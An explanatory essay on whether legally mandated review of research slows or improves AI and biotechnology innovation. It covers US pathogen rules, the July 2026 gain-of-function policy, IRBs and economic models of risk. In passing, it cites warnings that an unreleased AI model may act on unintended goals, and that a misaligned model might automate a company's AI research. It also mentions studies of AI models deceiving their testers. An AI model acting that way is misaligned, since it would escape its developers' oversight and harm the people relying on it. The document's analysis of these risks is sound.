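# Whether legally mandated oversight of research would slow or improve AI and biotechnology innovation

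## What is legally mandated oversight of research, and how is innovation measured?

Most research needs no one's permission, but someone outside the project must agree before a company tests a new drug on patients or a university laboratory alters a dangerous virus. Governments developed these checks for medicine and biology over several decades, often in response to a particular accident or alarming experiment, and are now deciding whether to apply them to some AI research. People disagree about whether such checks slow or improve innovation in AI and biotechnology.

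Mandatory review is a check that research must pass because a law or a condition of public funding requires it. Oversight is broader and also includes inspections, reporting duties and penalties. Much of the argument concerns dual-use research, research done for good ends whose results or materials could also cause serious harm. The best-known case in biology is gain-of-function research, in which an experiment gives an organism a new or stronger property. The term covers a great deal of ordinary laboratory work, but the dispute is about experiments that make pathogens more dangerous, usually to learn how they might evolve. In AI, the worry centres on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time.

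### Research and products

Oversight of research determines whether someone may run an experiment, while oversight of products determines whether someone may sell or release the result. American drug law has both. A company may not ship a drug across state lines until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has approved it for marketing. To test an unapproved drug, the company must send it to doctors in many states, so it needs an exemption. It gets one by filing a research application, according to the FDA's *Investigational New Drug (IND) Application*. It then waits 30 days before starting the trial, as Kansas State University's *FDA Investigational New Drug (IND)* guidance for researchers explains, while the agency checks that the subjects will not face unreasonable risk. The FDA later decides whether the drug may go on sale, based on the trial results.

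This separation suits drugs because an untested drug harms nobody while it is in storage. It is harder to apply to AI because a training run produces the model's weights, a large file of numbers that is both the result of the experiment and the product the company sells.

The European Union's AI Act nonetheless exempts some research. Article 2, as reproduced by the Emerging Technology Observatory, excludes models developed and put into service solely for scientific research, as well as research, testing and development before a model reaches the market or enters service. The European Commission likewise describes research and prototyping before release as outside the Act. Wernick and Meding (2025), in *EU AI Act's Research Exemptions Can Break the Publication Norms*, argue that a researcher who uploads a model to a public repository alongside a paper, as the major machine-learning conferences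 encourage, may be placing it on the market and so losing the exemption, even if the download is free. Their reading depends partly on what counts as commercial activity, which they acknowledge is ambiguous.

Companies raise the opposite problem, because they can use a model for a long time without releasing it. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal deployment in the AI Act*, treats it as an open question whether the Act covers such use, and notes that OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before releasing it. METR, an organisation that tests models for dangerous abilities, points out in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) that even before a model is released, thieves can steal its weights, employees can misuse it, and it may act on goals nobody intended. Training is also harder to undo than release, because the weights can still be stolen after a company withdraws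 a model from the public. AI Futures Notes' *Beware delaying public deployment* goes further, arguing that once a company has let a misaligned model automate its AI research, a check at public release will probably come too late.

METR compares powerful models to dangerous pathogens, which laboratories must secure long before deploying anything. The comparison seems right for a model that could help build a biological weapon, but it doesn't justify reviewing the training of a program that sorts photographs. So a rule for AI research needs a lower limit, and legislators have often used a compute threshold, an amount of training computation above which legal duties begin.

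### What a regime has to settle

Oversight can rest on a statute, which can bind everyone, or on a condition of funding, which binds only those who take public money. The government enforces a funding condition by withdrawing the money.

By US statute, only registered laboratories and cleared staff may hold certain dangerous pathogens and toxins, known as select agents. Private companies must register just as universities must. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026), a briefing for Congress, no other overarching federal law on biosafety carries enforceable legal penalties. Most other American rules are conditions of funding, including the July 2026 policy that prohibits federal money for dangerous gain-of-function research (United States Government, 2026). According to a footnote in that policy, stopping all such work by American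 institutions would require further legislation. Funding conditions may leave out a sizeable share of research, since the Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* (2025) cites an estimate that about a quarter of US research on human pathogens happens in the private sector.

Still, funding conditions can reach beyond the funded project. Under *Research Involving Recombinant or Synthetic Nucleic Acid Molecules*, from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), an institution that takes NIH money for work with engineered DNA must apply the agency's safety guidelines to all such work, including projects NIH does not fund. A breach of the 2026 policy can lead to exclusion from federal life-science funding for up to five years, which would force many university laboratories to close.

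The timing of oversight also matters. Review before the work starts can stop a bad project, but it delays good ones. Inspection during the work lets people start at once and can catch a project that has drifted from its plan, though perhaps only after the dangerous step. Liability afterwards, through fines, damages or lost funding, places little burden on a careful researcher at the start, but it is a poor remedy for harm that nobody can reverse or afford to compensate. Real regimes combine these approaches. Under the United States Government policy, researchers declare before applying for money whether their project might count as dangerous gain-of-function work, and a national body may audit up to a quarter of the negative declarations each year.

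Oversight also varies in what it reviews, which may be a project, a laboratory, a person, a material or a model. The select agent programme mainly covers places and people, and its 2023 register held 226 entities and 8,599 individuals, according to the Congressional Research Service. Controls on materials apply at the point of supply. The Congressional Research Service reports that, under a White House policy of November 2026, recipients of federal life-science money must buy synthetic DNA only from certified suppliers, who verify both the customer and the sequence. Registering a laboratory or certifying a supplier can cover many experiments at once. Project review must be repeated for every proposal, but it is the only form of oversight that examines what the researcher plans to do. Neither approach suits AI models well, because people can use a single trained model for thousands of purposes,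 most of which never appeared in a proposal.

### Who does the reviewing

An institutional review board (IRB) is a committee that must approve research on human subjects before it starts. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Protection of Human Subjects* (2021), an IRB has at least five members, including a scientist, a non-scientist and someone with no other tie to the institution. It can approve a study, require changes or refuse it, and the institution's officials cannot overrule a refusal. The members check that risks to subjects are as low as sound design allows and reasonable given what the study may teach, and that subjects give informed consent. IRBs use tiered review, which sorts projects by risk and examines only the riskier ones closely. Some studies are exempt, a single experienced member can approve certain minimal-risk ones, and the full board votes on the rest.

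An IRB's job is to protect the people in a study, and the regulations direct its members not to consider the possible long-range effects of applying the knowledge the study produces. This deliberate exclusion leaves a large gap in oversight of dual-use research, because an IRB could approve a project that endangers people outside the study.

An IRB, unlike an adviser, can refuse to approve a study. At the University of Zurich, researchers ran a secret AI experiment on users of the discussion site Reddit. 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing Formal Legal Demands Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* reports that the university's ethics committee had warned them the study would be "exceptionally challenging" and recommended changes. The committee's decisions were not legally binding. After an outcry, the researchers chose not to publish. An American IRB with authority over the same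 study could have required its changes before the study began.

An institutional biosafety committee (IBC) is a local committee that reviews laboratory work with engineered or hazardous biological material. NIH requires it to check that the procedures, staff and facilities are adequate. A 2022 experiment at Boston University shows a difficulty with local review. To find out why omicron caused milder disease, researchers put its spike protein onto an older strain of the COVID-19 virus. Reviewers at the university and city health officials had vetted the work. The hybrid killed 80 percent of the infected mice, while omicron killed none and the older strain killed all of them (Gillum and Vogel, 2022, *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*). After headlines about a deadlier virus, the federal institute that funds infectious-disease research said it would look into the experiment. The university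 replied that the government had not directly funded the work and that the virus had gained no function. Whether the virus gained function depends on whether it is compared with omicron or the older strain, and Gillum and Vogel report that each institution was interpreting the federal policies for itself.

A national reviewer is a single body that judges the highest-risk proposals for the whole country. The US health department had one for enhanced pandemic pathogens until 2024, and it reviewed only four projects, according to *Research Reviews*, a page from ASPR, the department's preparedness office. Two were studies of how bird flu might spread among mammals. They passed scientific peer review in 2013, lost funding for the disputed experiments in a federal pause that began in October 2014, and reached the national reviewers in 2018. The reviewers accepted both with changes, and the funder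 paid for them in 2019. The reviewers rejected the parts of the other two projects that involved enhanced pathogens, and the funder paid for the rest of one project but none of the other.

### Measuring innovation

Innovation means new knowledge, methods and products that people put to use. Nobody can count that directly, so researchers count things close to it.

| Measure | What it captures | What it misses |
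|---|---|---|
| Papers | Published output of a field | Quality, and work that companies keep private |
| Papers per dollar | Output for a given amount of funding | Costs that fall outside the grant |
| Time to start | Delay between application and permission | Projects that nobody submitted |
| Entry | New researchers and firms joining a field | What established groups quietly drop |
| Location | Where the work takes place | Whether it would have moved anyway |
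| Direction | The topics and methods people choose | Whether the new choice is a better one |

Time to start is the easiest of these measures to collect and probably the most misleading on its own. It leaves out deterrence, the loss of good projects that researchers never propose because they expect trouble with review. A committee that researchers fear might even have a short average time to start, because only the easy cases reach it.

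Papers per dollar accounts for changes in a field's budget, which a raw count of papers does not. But Gillum and Vogel note that federal grants do not let researchers charge biosafety staff to a project, so institutions pay for them separately, and a ratio of papers to grant money leaves out that expense. Location has a different weakness, because research that moves abroad lowers American output without changing the world's. KPBS (2017) reported that during the funding pause some scientists wondered whether the work would move to overseas laboratories beyond the reach of the restrictions. No measure in the table counts accidents prevented, so a study can use all of them well and still capture only the drawbacks of oversight.

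Oversight can also slow research without making it worse, though people often argue as if one proved the other. The disputed experiments in the two bird-flu projects went unfunded for more than four years, from the start of the pause in October 2014 until 2019. That was a loss of time, but the national reviewers also changed the projects, aiming to raise their benefits and lower their risks. If the changes worked, the research was later and better. A field can also keep up its pace and get worse, if its members protect their output by studying only topics that no committee will question.

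Steering research toward safer methods can also leave some questions unanswered. Some scientists propose safer substitutes for gain-of-function experiments, such as testing mutations in weakened strains. Defenders of the experiments reply, according to the Congressional Research Service, that only gain-of-function work can prove that a wild virus could acquire the ability to cause a pandemic. In the bird-flu cases, government reviewers found no less risky method that would answer the question equally well, according to ASPR, so redirecting those projects would have meant giving up the answer.

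### The two positions

Supporters of mandatory review argue that the people who want research done should not decide whether it goes ahead, however honest they are. The researcher gets the paper or the product, while a leaked pathogen or a stolen model can injure people who never agreed to the experiment, on a scale that no later penalty can repair. Gillum and Vogel add that guidelines without enforceable penalties provide little accountability. Binding rules need not add confusion. In *Mitigating Risks from Dual-Use Research* (2023), the Institute for Progress called for a single federal policy with clear risk thresholds, numerical where possible, to replace a patchwork that institutions struggle to follow.

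Critics think this accounts for the dangers of research but not the dangers of going without it. KPBS reported that Samuel Stanley, who chaired the federal biosecurity advisory board, feared the funding pause had delayed vital work and called nature "the ultimate bioterrorist". The experts in Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026) also warn that the latest restrictions could weaken preparedness for outbreaks. Researchers often cannot predict what they will find, so a committee cannot reliably identify dangerous experiments beforehand, and a definition broad enough to cover them all will also cover a lot of harmless work. The most determined groups can move to a country or a private company with looser rules, while more cautious groups may choose another subject, and nobody will know what they would have discovered if they had stayed.

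## How could mandatory review slow research, and how could it help?

Mandatory review can slow research even if the committee eventually approves every project. Review delays a project's benefits, so if the project would have led to a vaccine, people will catch the disease in the meantime. The delays add up when each experiment depends on the last. If five successive experiments each need a three-month review, the reviews add fifteen months, while a single three-month review of the whole programme adds only three. Delay can harm the public less than it harms the researcher. If a rival would soon have made the same discovery, the researcher loses the credit but the public still gets the result.

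Review also requires paperwork, which takes time scientists could spend on experiments, and institutions have to pay for committees and administrators. Much of this burden is fixed, because a form takes about as long for a small project as for a large one. A company with a compliance department can spread the expense over hundreds of projects, but a three-person laboratory can't. Review may therefore change who does research as well as how much they do.

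Committees will sometimes block good projects or demand changes that remove the reason for doing them. Their incentives probably push them that way. Reviewers will be blamed if they approve an experiment that ends in disaster, but nobody will know if a project they refused would have led to a cure.

Deterrence is even harder to observe, because researchers who are deterred never submit an application that could be counted. Liability law offers some evidence. *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) cites Galasso and Luo's finding that patenting of implants fell by 35 percent after a potential extension of product liability. Patents are an imperfect measure of invention, and these inventors feared lawsuits rather than a review committee. Still, the prospect of legal trouble seems to have deterred them even though nobody had ordered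 them to stop.

### What review can prevent

The most obvious benefit is fewer accidents. R&D World describes a laboratory explosion that cost an American student three fingers and permanently damaged his eyes. The Department of Homeland Security had funded the work through a $3.6 million grant to twelve universities and set almost no safety requirements. The laboratory had no written limit on how much explosive material a researcher could make, and the group had already had two near misses, one after somebody mistakenly made 30 grams. A reviewer who asked for a written limit would have dealt with one of the failures investigators later found.

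After the explosion, the department shut the project's laboratories for ten months. A three-month review beforehand would have taken less time, so review can also protect a field from a later shutdown or ban. But this comparison overstates the benefit of review because it includes only the project that went wrong. A rule would also have delayed many laboratories that would never have had an explosion.

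Review can also lead researchers to choose safer methods. In *Laboratory Safety and Research Productivity*, Galasso, Luo and Zhu (2023) studied the University of California after a research assistant died in 2008. The university responded with more frequent inspections, stricter protocols for dangerous chemicals and more training, according to Safety+Health. Galasso and colleagues compared "wet" laboratories, which handle chemical and biological substances, with "dry" ones, which do theory and computation and so had little reason to change. Publication rates in the wet laboratories did not change significantly relative to those in the dry ones. The wet laboratories that had most often used dangerous compounds cut back on flammable materials and unfamiliar hazardous compounds, apparently without changing their overall research agenda.

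This is encouraging, but the university regulated how people handled chemicals, and no committee decided which projects could go ahead. It is also unclear how much safer the laboratories became. Gibson, Schröder and Wayne, who worked at the university, report rapid improvements in compliance, such as wider use of protective equipment, but better compliance doesn't necessarily mean fewer injuries.

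Clear rules could encourage some research. A scientist who doesn't know whether an experiment is allowed may avoid it, and an approval removes that doubt before anyone spends money. The implant inventors were responding to a law that might change, so some of them might have carried on under a strict rule they understood. But a vague rule would not help them and could deter more people than no rule at all.

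Public trust is the hardest benefit to measure. Patients may be more willing to join a trial, and neighbours more willing to accept a high-security laboratory, if someone independent has checked the plans. That willingness will last only as long as they believe the check is real.

### When review pays

A simple formula can combine most of these costs and benefits for one project. Let *V* be the project's value to society, *r* the share of that value lost for each year of delay, *d* the delay in years, *c* the cost of compliance, and *f* the share of good projects that reviewers wrongly block or researchers never propose. On the other side, let *p* be the chance of a serious accident, *H* the harm it would do, and *s* the share of that harm which review removes. Review pays when

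*s* × *p* × *H* > *c* + (*r* × *d* × *V*) + (*f* × *V*).

In an example with invented figures, a project is worth $2 million and loses 10 percent of its value for each year of delay. Review takes three months, costs $20,000 in paperwork, causes 2 percent of good projects to be lost, and removes 30 percent of the expected harm. The delay then costs $50,000 and lost projects cost an average of $40,000 per project reviewed, so the total with paperwork is $110,000. Since review removes 30 percent of the harm, the expected harm (*p* × *H*) must exceed about $367,000 for review to be worthwhile.

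Suppose the project has a 2 in a million chance of causing an accident. If the accident would do $1 trillion of damage, as a pandemic might, the expected harm is $2 million. Review costs $110,000 and reduces that harm by $600,000, so it easily pays for itself. If the worst accident would do $10 million of damage, the expected harm is $20, and the same review reduces it by only $6. Review of this less dangerous project would break even only if the chance of an accident were nearly 4 percent.

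The table changes one input at a time.

| Change to the example | Cost of review | Expected harm needed |
|---|---|---|
| None | $110,000 | $367,000 |
| Paperwork costs $40,000 | $130,000 | $433,000 |
| Review takes a year | $260,000 | $867,000 |
| 10 percent of good projects are lost | $270,000 | $900,000 |
| Review removes only 10 percent of the harm | $110,000 | $1.1 million |
| The project is worth $20 million | $920,000 | $3.1 million |

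The pandemic-risk project would still justify review in every row but the last. Delay and lost projects cost more when the research is more valuable, so a highly valuable project must pose a greater danger to justify the same review. For a small project, paperwork is the largest part of the cost. Reviewing a project worth only $100,000 would cost $24,500, about a quarter of the project's value, compared with 5.5 percent in the original example.

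But the answer depends mostly on *p* and *H*. Estimates of the chance of a pandemic can differ by a factor of a thousand, compared with perhaps a factor of four for how long a review takes (real estimates appear in a later section). If the chance of an accident were a tenth of what I have assumed here, review of the pandemic-risk project would no longer be worthwhile. *s* is also uncertain, and could be close to zero if critics are right that committees can't recognise dangerous experiments beforehand.

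The formula has no term for public trust, which probably makes review look worse than it is. It also leaves out displacement. If a blocked project moves abroad, the world still gets both its benefits and its dangers, so both *f* and *s* are too high. And it treats each project separately, although some research makes other research safer. A study of how AI models deceive their testers might prevent harm from hundreds of later models, so delaying it would do much more harm than one would expect from its budget.

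None of this requires special concern for distant generations. Shulman and Thornley argue in *Longtermism's Limited Role* that standard cost-benefit analysis already implies that governments should spend much more on reducing catastrophic risk. Their argument supports taking a large *H* seriously, but not any particular kind of review.

### What economic theory adds

The formula assumes that someone knows the danger. Economists have also studied how fast society should proceed with a technology when nobody knows how dangerous it is. Most of their models concern the technology's use or release, so the results apply to research only indirectly.

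*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models an economy whose industries can switch to a new technology that improves faster than the old one but may turn out to be disastrous. After a disaster, some industries could not switch back. Society learns about the danger by waiting, because each year without a disaster lowers the chance that the technology is disastrous. In the paper's example, that chance starts at 20 percent, and if the technology is disastrous, the disaster takes 20 years to arrive on average. By the paper's formula, 20 years without a disaster would lower the chance to about 8 percent, and 40 would lower it to about 3 percent.

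In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, the best policy is to adopt a new technology slowly at first and then speed up. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the technology improves by 2.6 percent a year and almost 60 years if it improves by 3.8 percent. The better technology should spread more slowly because Acemoglu and Lensman assume that a more capable technology does more damage when it goes wrong, and because a short delay gives up little of the long-run benefit when growth is fast. Private firms adopt too quickly because they bear only part of the damage. The government can improve on this with a policy resembling tiered review, which keeps the technology out of the most hazardous industries until a set date and lets the others use it.

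Gans objects that people may discover harms only by using the technology. To illustrate his model with hypothetical numbers, suppose AI brings a $1 benefit in each of two periods but has a 40 percent chance of being harmful, in which case it also does $3 of damage per period. If society couldn't learn from using AI, it should reject it, since the expected damage of $1.20 per period exceeds the benefit. But if full use in the first period reveals whether AI is harmful, and society can then stop, trying it loses 20 cents on average in that period and gives a 60 percent chance of gaining $1 in the next. Trying it at once is then the better choice, provided people don't discount the future too heavily.

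This argument is strong for harms that people can notice and reverse, but much weaker for an escaped pathogen or stolen model weights. Gans finds that caution regains its value when adoption is irreversible. Acemoglu and Lensman's result is also hard to apply to research, because their model assumes that society learns at the same speed whatever it does, and research is one of the main ways people learn about danger. A rule that delayed safety experiments would therefore make waiting less useful.

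Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, allow for learning both by waiting and by doing. They propose an adaptive speed limit. The regulator caps how far a firm may scale up a technology in each period and revises the cap as evidence arrives. They prove that this gives the best worst-case guarantee when the regulator doesn't know what the firm has learned or how much risk it wants to take. A firm that goes slower than the cap may have private reasons for caution, and the public benefits from that caution too. The regulator still has to measure the technology's scale and work out the right cap, which would be difficult for a research programme whose results nobody can predict.

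Developers and regulators also disagree about the danger. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) assume that developers are more optimistic than society and that the regulator can't observe their true beliefs. Making developers pay for damage then works badly, because optimists don't expect to pay much. If the regulator instead taxes them according to their stated beliefs, they will pretend to be pessimists to lower the bill. Guerreiro and colleagues show that the regulator can reach the best outcome by requiring a trial on a limited number of users when uncertainty is high, then approving or withdrawing the product based on the results. When uncertainty is low, the regulator should allow full release without a trial.

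This is the most direct theoretical support for mandatory review, but it relies on generous assumptions. Guerreiro and colleagues judge the outcome by the regulator's beliefs, so a regulator who is too fearful counts as right by definition. They also leave out the fixed cost of testing, which they note would leave some algorithms neither tested nor released. In their conclusion, they warn that dominant firms could capture the regulator and that high compliance costs could stifle innovation. The result also depends on how the model is set up. In an earlier version under the same title, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2023) found that neither approval nor mandatory testing was enough, and that testing combined with liability came close to the best outcome when tests were cheap.

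In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) asks how much risk of human extinction would be worth accepting for faster growth. Suppose advanced AI raises growth to 10 percent a year but carries a 1 percent risk of extinction for each year of use. Americans today value a year of life at about six times their annual consumption, and this multiple rises as they get richer. In this model, they should use the AI until the multiple reaches ten, the growth rate divided by the annual risk. If the risk is 2 percent a year, the limit is five, which is already below six, so they should never turn the AI on.

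In the model, how long people should run the AI depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value to people who already have plenty. Under one common assumption (logarithmic utility), they should run it for 40 years, become 55 times richer and accept a one in three chance of extinction. If extra consumption loses its value somewhat faster, they should stop after four and a half years, with a 4 percent chance of extinction. Economists use both assumptions, so the model can't be used to determine how cautious to be.

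The acceptable risk is much higher if AI also brings medical progress. In a second version of the model, society decides once whether to adopt AI. Under the more cautious assumption, it should accept an extinction risk of up to 4.9 percent for faster growth alone, but up to 29 percent if AI also halves the death rate. This is because extra consumption matters less as people get richer, while extra years of life don't lose value in the same way. The result supports critics of mandatory review, at least for research that could save many lives.

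But Jones's model includes no way for society to make the AI safer, which is much of the point of review. Houlden, in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’: An Extension for EAs*, adds a six-month pause that lowers the annual risk from 1 percent to 0.95 or 0.9 percent. In most of Houlden's cases, the pause does more harm than good because the safety gain is too small to make up for the delayed growth, but in the most favourable case it raises the value of the future by more than 3 percent. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, also addresses this omission and finds that spending at least 1 percent of GDP a year on reducing the risk is justified in most scenarios, even if future generations are given no weight.

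The value of a delay may therefore be large or small, depending on how people use it. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) considers an AI company that would have a 75 percent chance of causing a catastrophe if it developed at full speed, a figure taken from forecasters at the AI Futures Project. The company could instead put all its computing power into safety research at first, and then follow its original development path. Its computing power doubles every six months, so if it starts a year late, keeping to that path takes an eighth of its computers instead of half. It can use many of the others for more safety research. The plan has to keep monthly risk under a cap and meet a development deadline. Even if safety research is only just productive enough for the plan to do both, the risk of catastrophe falls to 8 percent, and customers lose 13 percent of the value of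 five years of service. If safety research is less productive than that, this plan fails, though a different one might work. Nobody has yet measured how productive safety research is.

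## Which life-science research must already be reviewed?

Several overlapping sets of rules govern American life-science research, and one project may have to satisfy all of them. Suppose a virologist at an American university wants NIH money to study H5N1 bird flu, which has spread among dairy cattle. She plans to grow the virus in the presence of a common antiviral drug to see whether resistant variants appear. The rules she would have to follow are those in force in December 2026.

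### Permission to hold the virus

The virologist first needs permission to have the virus. Highly pathogenic bird flu is a select agent, so her university must register the laboratory with the Federal Select Agent Program, which the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and the Department of Agriculture run. The FBI must check the background of everyone who will have access to the virus. Inspectors visit registered laboratories, and the programme requires separate approval for a few kinds of experiment, including some that would make a select agent resistant to drugs.

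Breaking these rules is an offence regardless of who paid for the work. Someone who knowingly holds a select agent without registering can go to prison for up to five years. The statute also allows civil fines of up to $250,000 for an individual and $500,000 for an institution, before adjustments for inflation.

The programme applies to a list of dangerous agents, so a laboratory can easily tell whether the rules cover its work. But an experiment that starts with an unlisted agent can still be dangerous. Seasonal flu is not on the list, so a laboratory can alter a seasonal strain without registering.

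### The July 2026 policy

The policy the White House approved on July 20, 2026 is meant to address this problem. It replaces federal policies from 2012, 2014, 2017 and 2024. *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (Cobb, 2026) describes the change as a shift in focus from a limited list of pathogens to the possible consequences of the research.

Under the United States Government policy, research counts as dangerous gain-of-function work if it passes a test with two parts. It must seek, achieve or have a substantial risk of achieving at least one of these outcomes:

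1. making the harm that a biological agent causes worse, which includes creating mirror organisms (hypothetical life built from mirror images of the usual biological molecules)
2. disrupting a helpful immune response or making a vaccine less effective
3. making the agent resistant to useful drugs or other treatments, or harder to detect
4. making the agent more stable, more transmissible or easier to spread
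5. changing which species or tissues the agent infects
6. making a population of people, animals or plants more susceptible to the agent
7. creating or recreating an eradicated or extinct agent.

The research must also be capable of causing "significant negative societal consequences". Without this second condition, the policy would cover a lot of harmless work, because its definition of a biological agent includes any microbe that can sicken a plant or spoil food. Vaccine makers, for instance, adapt flu strains to grow in eggs, which changes what the virus infects, but it's hard to see how a weakened vaccine strain could damage society. The policy's examples of such consequences include a surge in hospital admissions that impairs the health system, and trade losses in agriculture. An information hazard can also count, so a project might meet the condition because of what it would publish.

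The federal government can't fund dangerous gain-of-function research, and it can fund "potential" dangerous gain-of-function research only after a national body has reviewed it. The two categories differ mainly in how likely the listed outcome is.

| Chance of a listed outcome, where serious consequences could follow | Treatment |
|---|---|
| The project seeks or achieves it, or has a "substantial risk" of doing so | No federal money |
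| Experts would expect it with a "non-trivial likelihood" | National review before funding |
| Technically possible but "highly unlikely" | No national review |

The policy gives no numbers for these phrases and doesn't define "substantial". If experts put the chance of a listed outcome at 5 percent, one official might refuse to fund the project and another might send it for review. The role of benefits is also unclear. According to a footnote, officials should weigh a project's possible contribution to medical treatments against its possible harm. That could mean that a large enough benefit takes a project out of the prohibited category, or only that benefits matter in borderline cases.

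### The flu proposal, step by step

NIH could not fund the virologist's original plan. She is seeking drug resistance, which is the third outcome, and a drug-resistant H5N1 virus could plausibly do serious harm to public health.

So she redesigns the project to test whether virus samples from infected cattle already resist the drug, and to study how the drug attaches to one viral protein, using a synthetic copy of the gene that encodes it. The new version could show whether resistant viruses are already circulating, but not how easily new ones could arise, which was her original question.

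Viruses mutate as they grow, so a resistant variant might still appear by accident while she tests the samples. She decides that experts would consider this more than a remote possibility, and attests in writing that her project is potential dangerous gain-of-function research.

Before applying for the money, she must also complete an initial risk-benefit analysis with a university committee, which the policy calls an institutional review entity. The committee has at least five members with expertise in the life sciences and no conflict of interest. Unlike an IRB, it does not have to include a non-scientist, although the policy encourages universities to add local residents and members of the biosafety committee. A designated university official then certifies, under penalty of law, that the application is truthful.

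If NIH is interested in funding the project, the virologist and the committee write a full risk-benefit assessment and a risk mitigation plan. The plan includes changes to keep the experiments from becoming dangerous gain-of-function work, and safeguards such as cybersecurity and limits on who can enter the laboratory. Waiting until this point to do the full assessment is sensible because it spares researchers from doing one for proposals that NIH would have turned down anyway.

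NIH passes the documents to a single review body for the whole federal government. Its members are to include experts in microbiology, medicine and biosafety, and people who know about ethics, law enforcement and national security. They should make a recommendation within 90 days "to the extent practicable", and NIH then decides. The 90 days begin only when the body has the documents, so the total delay will be longer than the three months I assumed in the earlier example. The funding agencies set up the body and officials can sit on it, so although the policy describes it as an independent third party, it is probably less independent of the government than of the virologist.

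The head of an agency can request an expedited review if the benefits appear to exceed the risks and the research is either critical to national security or needed to respond to a declared emergency. This review should take no more than 30 days. The virologist's research might qualify if H5N1 began to spread between people and the government declared an emergency.

Suppose the reviewers recommend the project and NIH funds it. The university committee must check at least once a year that she is following the plan. In the second year, one of her virus cultures becomes much more resistant to the drug than her original samples. If the work may now meet the definition of dangerous gain-of-function research, she must stop immediately and notify the committee, the designated official and NIH within 24 hours. When she publishes, a journal may ask her to describe the precautions she took. The policy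 also suggests that editors consider stricter review for papers like hers, but doesn't require it.

### What happens to a researcher who says no

The virologist could have attested that her redesigned project raised no concern. NIH staff would still have looked at her attestation if they were considering funding the proposal, and could have flagged the project themselves. The national body might also have caught a false attestation in a random audit, but the policy sets no minimum number of audits. Even if the body had audited the full 25 percent allowed each year, hers would have had a three in four chance of not being selected.

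The penalties are severe enough to make up for some of this. On top of the exclusion of up to five years, the government can immediately revoke the current federal funding of a researcher or institution that breaks the rules, and it may treat one researcher's violation as a violation by the whole university. Agencies must also state in each award that compliance is material to payment under the False Claims Act, which lets the government recover triple damages from those who defraud it. *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research and Restricts Certain International Projects* (Baer, 2026), a law firm's guide to the policy, warns of significant obligations to review, certify, monitor and report.

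These penalties can apply to researchers who fail to recognise that an experiment has unexpectedly become dangerous gain-of-function work, as well as to those who lie. Cautious researchers will therefore have good reason to declare projects that are probably harmless, because a delay of some months is less serious than the possible loss of their university's funding. If many do so, the national body will have a long queue and find it harder to meet the 90-day target.

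### What the July policy leaves out

Purely computational research is allowed, unless it involves a country, institution or person that the government has listed as a concern. The virologist could use an AI model to predict which mutations would make H5N1 resistant, or to design a new virus, without any review under this policy. The policy would apply once she proposed to make the virus in a laboratory. The White House is to convene a group of agencies to monitor research that combines AI and biology, but the group has no role in approving projects.

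This exemption protects a lot of useful work, and a design on a computer can't infect anyone. But the rest of the policy counts information hazards among the serious consequences of laboratory research, and a sufficiently good design could be an information hazard too, so the exemption is somewhat inconsistent with it.

Most privately funded work is also exempt. A company that takes no federal money is only "strongly encouraged" to adopt similar procedures, although ignoring this advice may affect its chances of getting federal money later. A university that does take federal money must check all its life-science research against the definitions, including projects funded by a foundation or company, and report any that qualify to its main federal funder every year. But the policy's ban applies only to federal funding, so the university could apparently report a privately funded gain-of-function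 project and continue it.

Federal agencies also may not fund life-science research in countries of concern or by listed foreign institutions and people. Before funding research that could reasonably threaten public health or security, in any other foreign country with inadequate oversight, an agency must assess the danger and whether the institution can supervise the work properly.

### Is the policy working yet?

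Agencies had 90 days, until October 18, 2026, to establish the national review body, and NIH had 120 days, until November 17, to issue guidance for universities. Neither the body nor the guidance seems to have been publicly announced by early December. The policy is inconsistent about the guidance deadline, since another passage gives agencies 180 days, until January 16, 2027, to issue their guidance. Universities have the same 180 days to set up their committees.

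The delay keeps some research on hold. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a notice to grant holders issued in July, continues the pause on projects that the agency flagged as potentially dangerous after a presidential order in May 2025. The pause will end only when both the guidance and the review body are in place. For now, the virologist's redesigned project would have to wait because, although the policy allows it in principle, she would have nobody to send it to for review.

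### The dispute over the wording

In *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*, Reardon (2026) reported for *Science* that even some supporters of tighter regulation feared the policy's vague wording would make the rules more confusing. She quoted Marc Lipsitch, a Stanford epidemiologist who has long argued for more control of risky pathogen research, as saying that officials' application of the policy could "range from too permissive to too restrictive".

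Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins, was harsher, telling Reardon she thought the policy was intended to "put a chill on all kinds of research" connected with infectious disease. The American Society for Microbiology (ASM 2026) supports strong oversight but objects to the policy's broad categories, and warns that shutting down the research they cover would leave the country less able to respond to outbreaks. An expert quoted by Infection Control Today asked what gap another committee would fill and who would choose its members.

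The United States Government says in its announcement that the policy combines several "complex and subjective policies" into one clear standard, and is not intended to impede basic or applied research or to stop the development of essential medical products. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that Jay Bhattacharya, the director of NIH, defended the policy in the *Wall Street Journal*, arguing that some research is too risky to pursue and that researchers, institutions and funders should all be accountable for assessing the danger.

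The government has a point, because researchers no longer have to work out which of several policies covers their project, and an experiment can't escape attention merely because its pathogen is missing from a list. But a single standard can still be vague. Two competent virologists could disagree about whether a project is prohibited, reviewable or exempt under the new policy, whereas people reading a list usually reach the same answer.

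The text also contradicts itself on points that don't involve scientific judgment. One passage requires a review committee only at institutions whose federally funded research could involve dangerous gain-of-function work, while another requires one at every institution that receives federal life-science money. A small college that uses federal money to study plant genetics can't tell whether it needs a committee. The policy also permits potential dangerous gain-of-function research after review and requires a risk mitigation plan for it, but defines that plan as one that does not explain how to allow such research.

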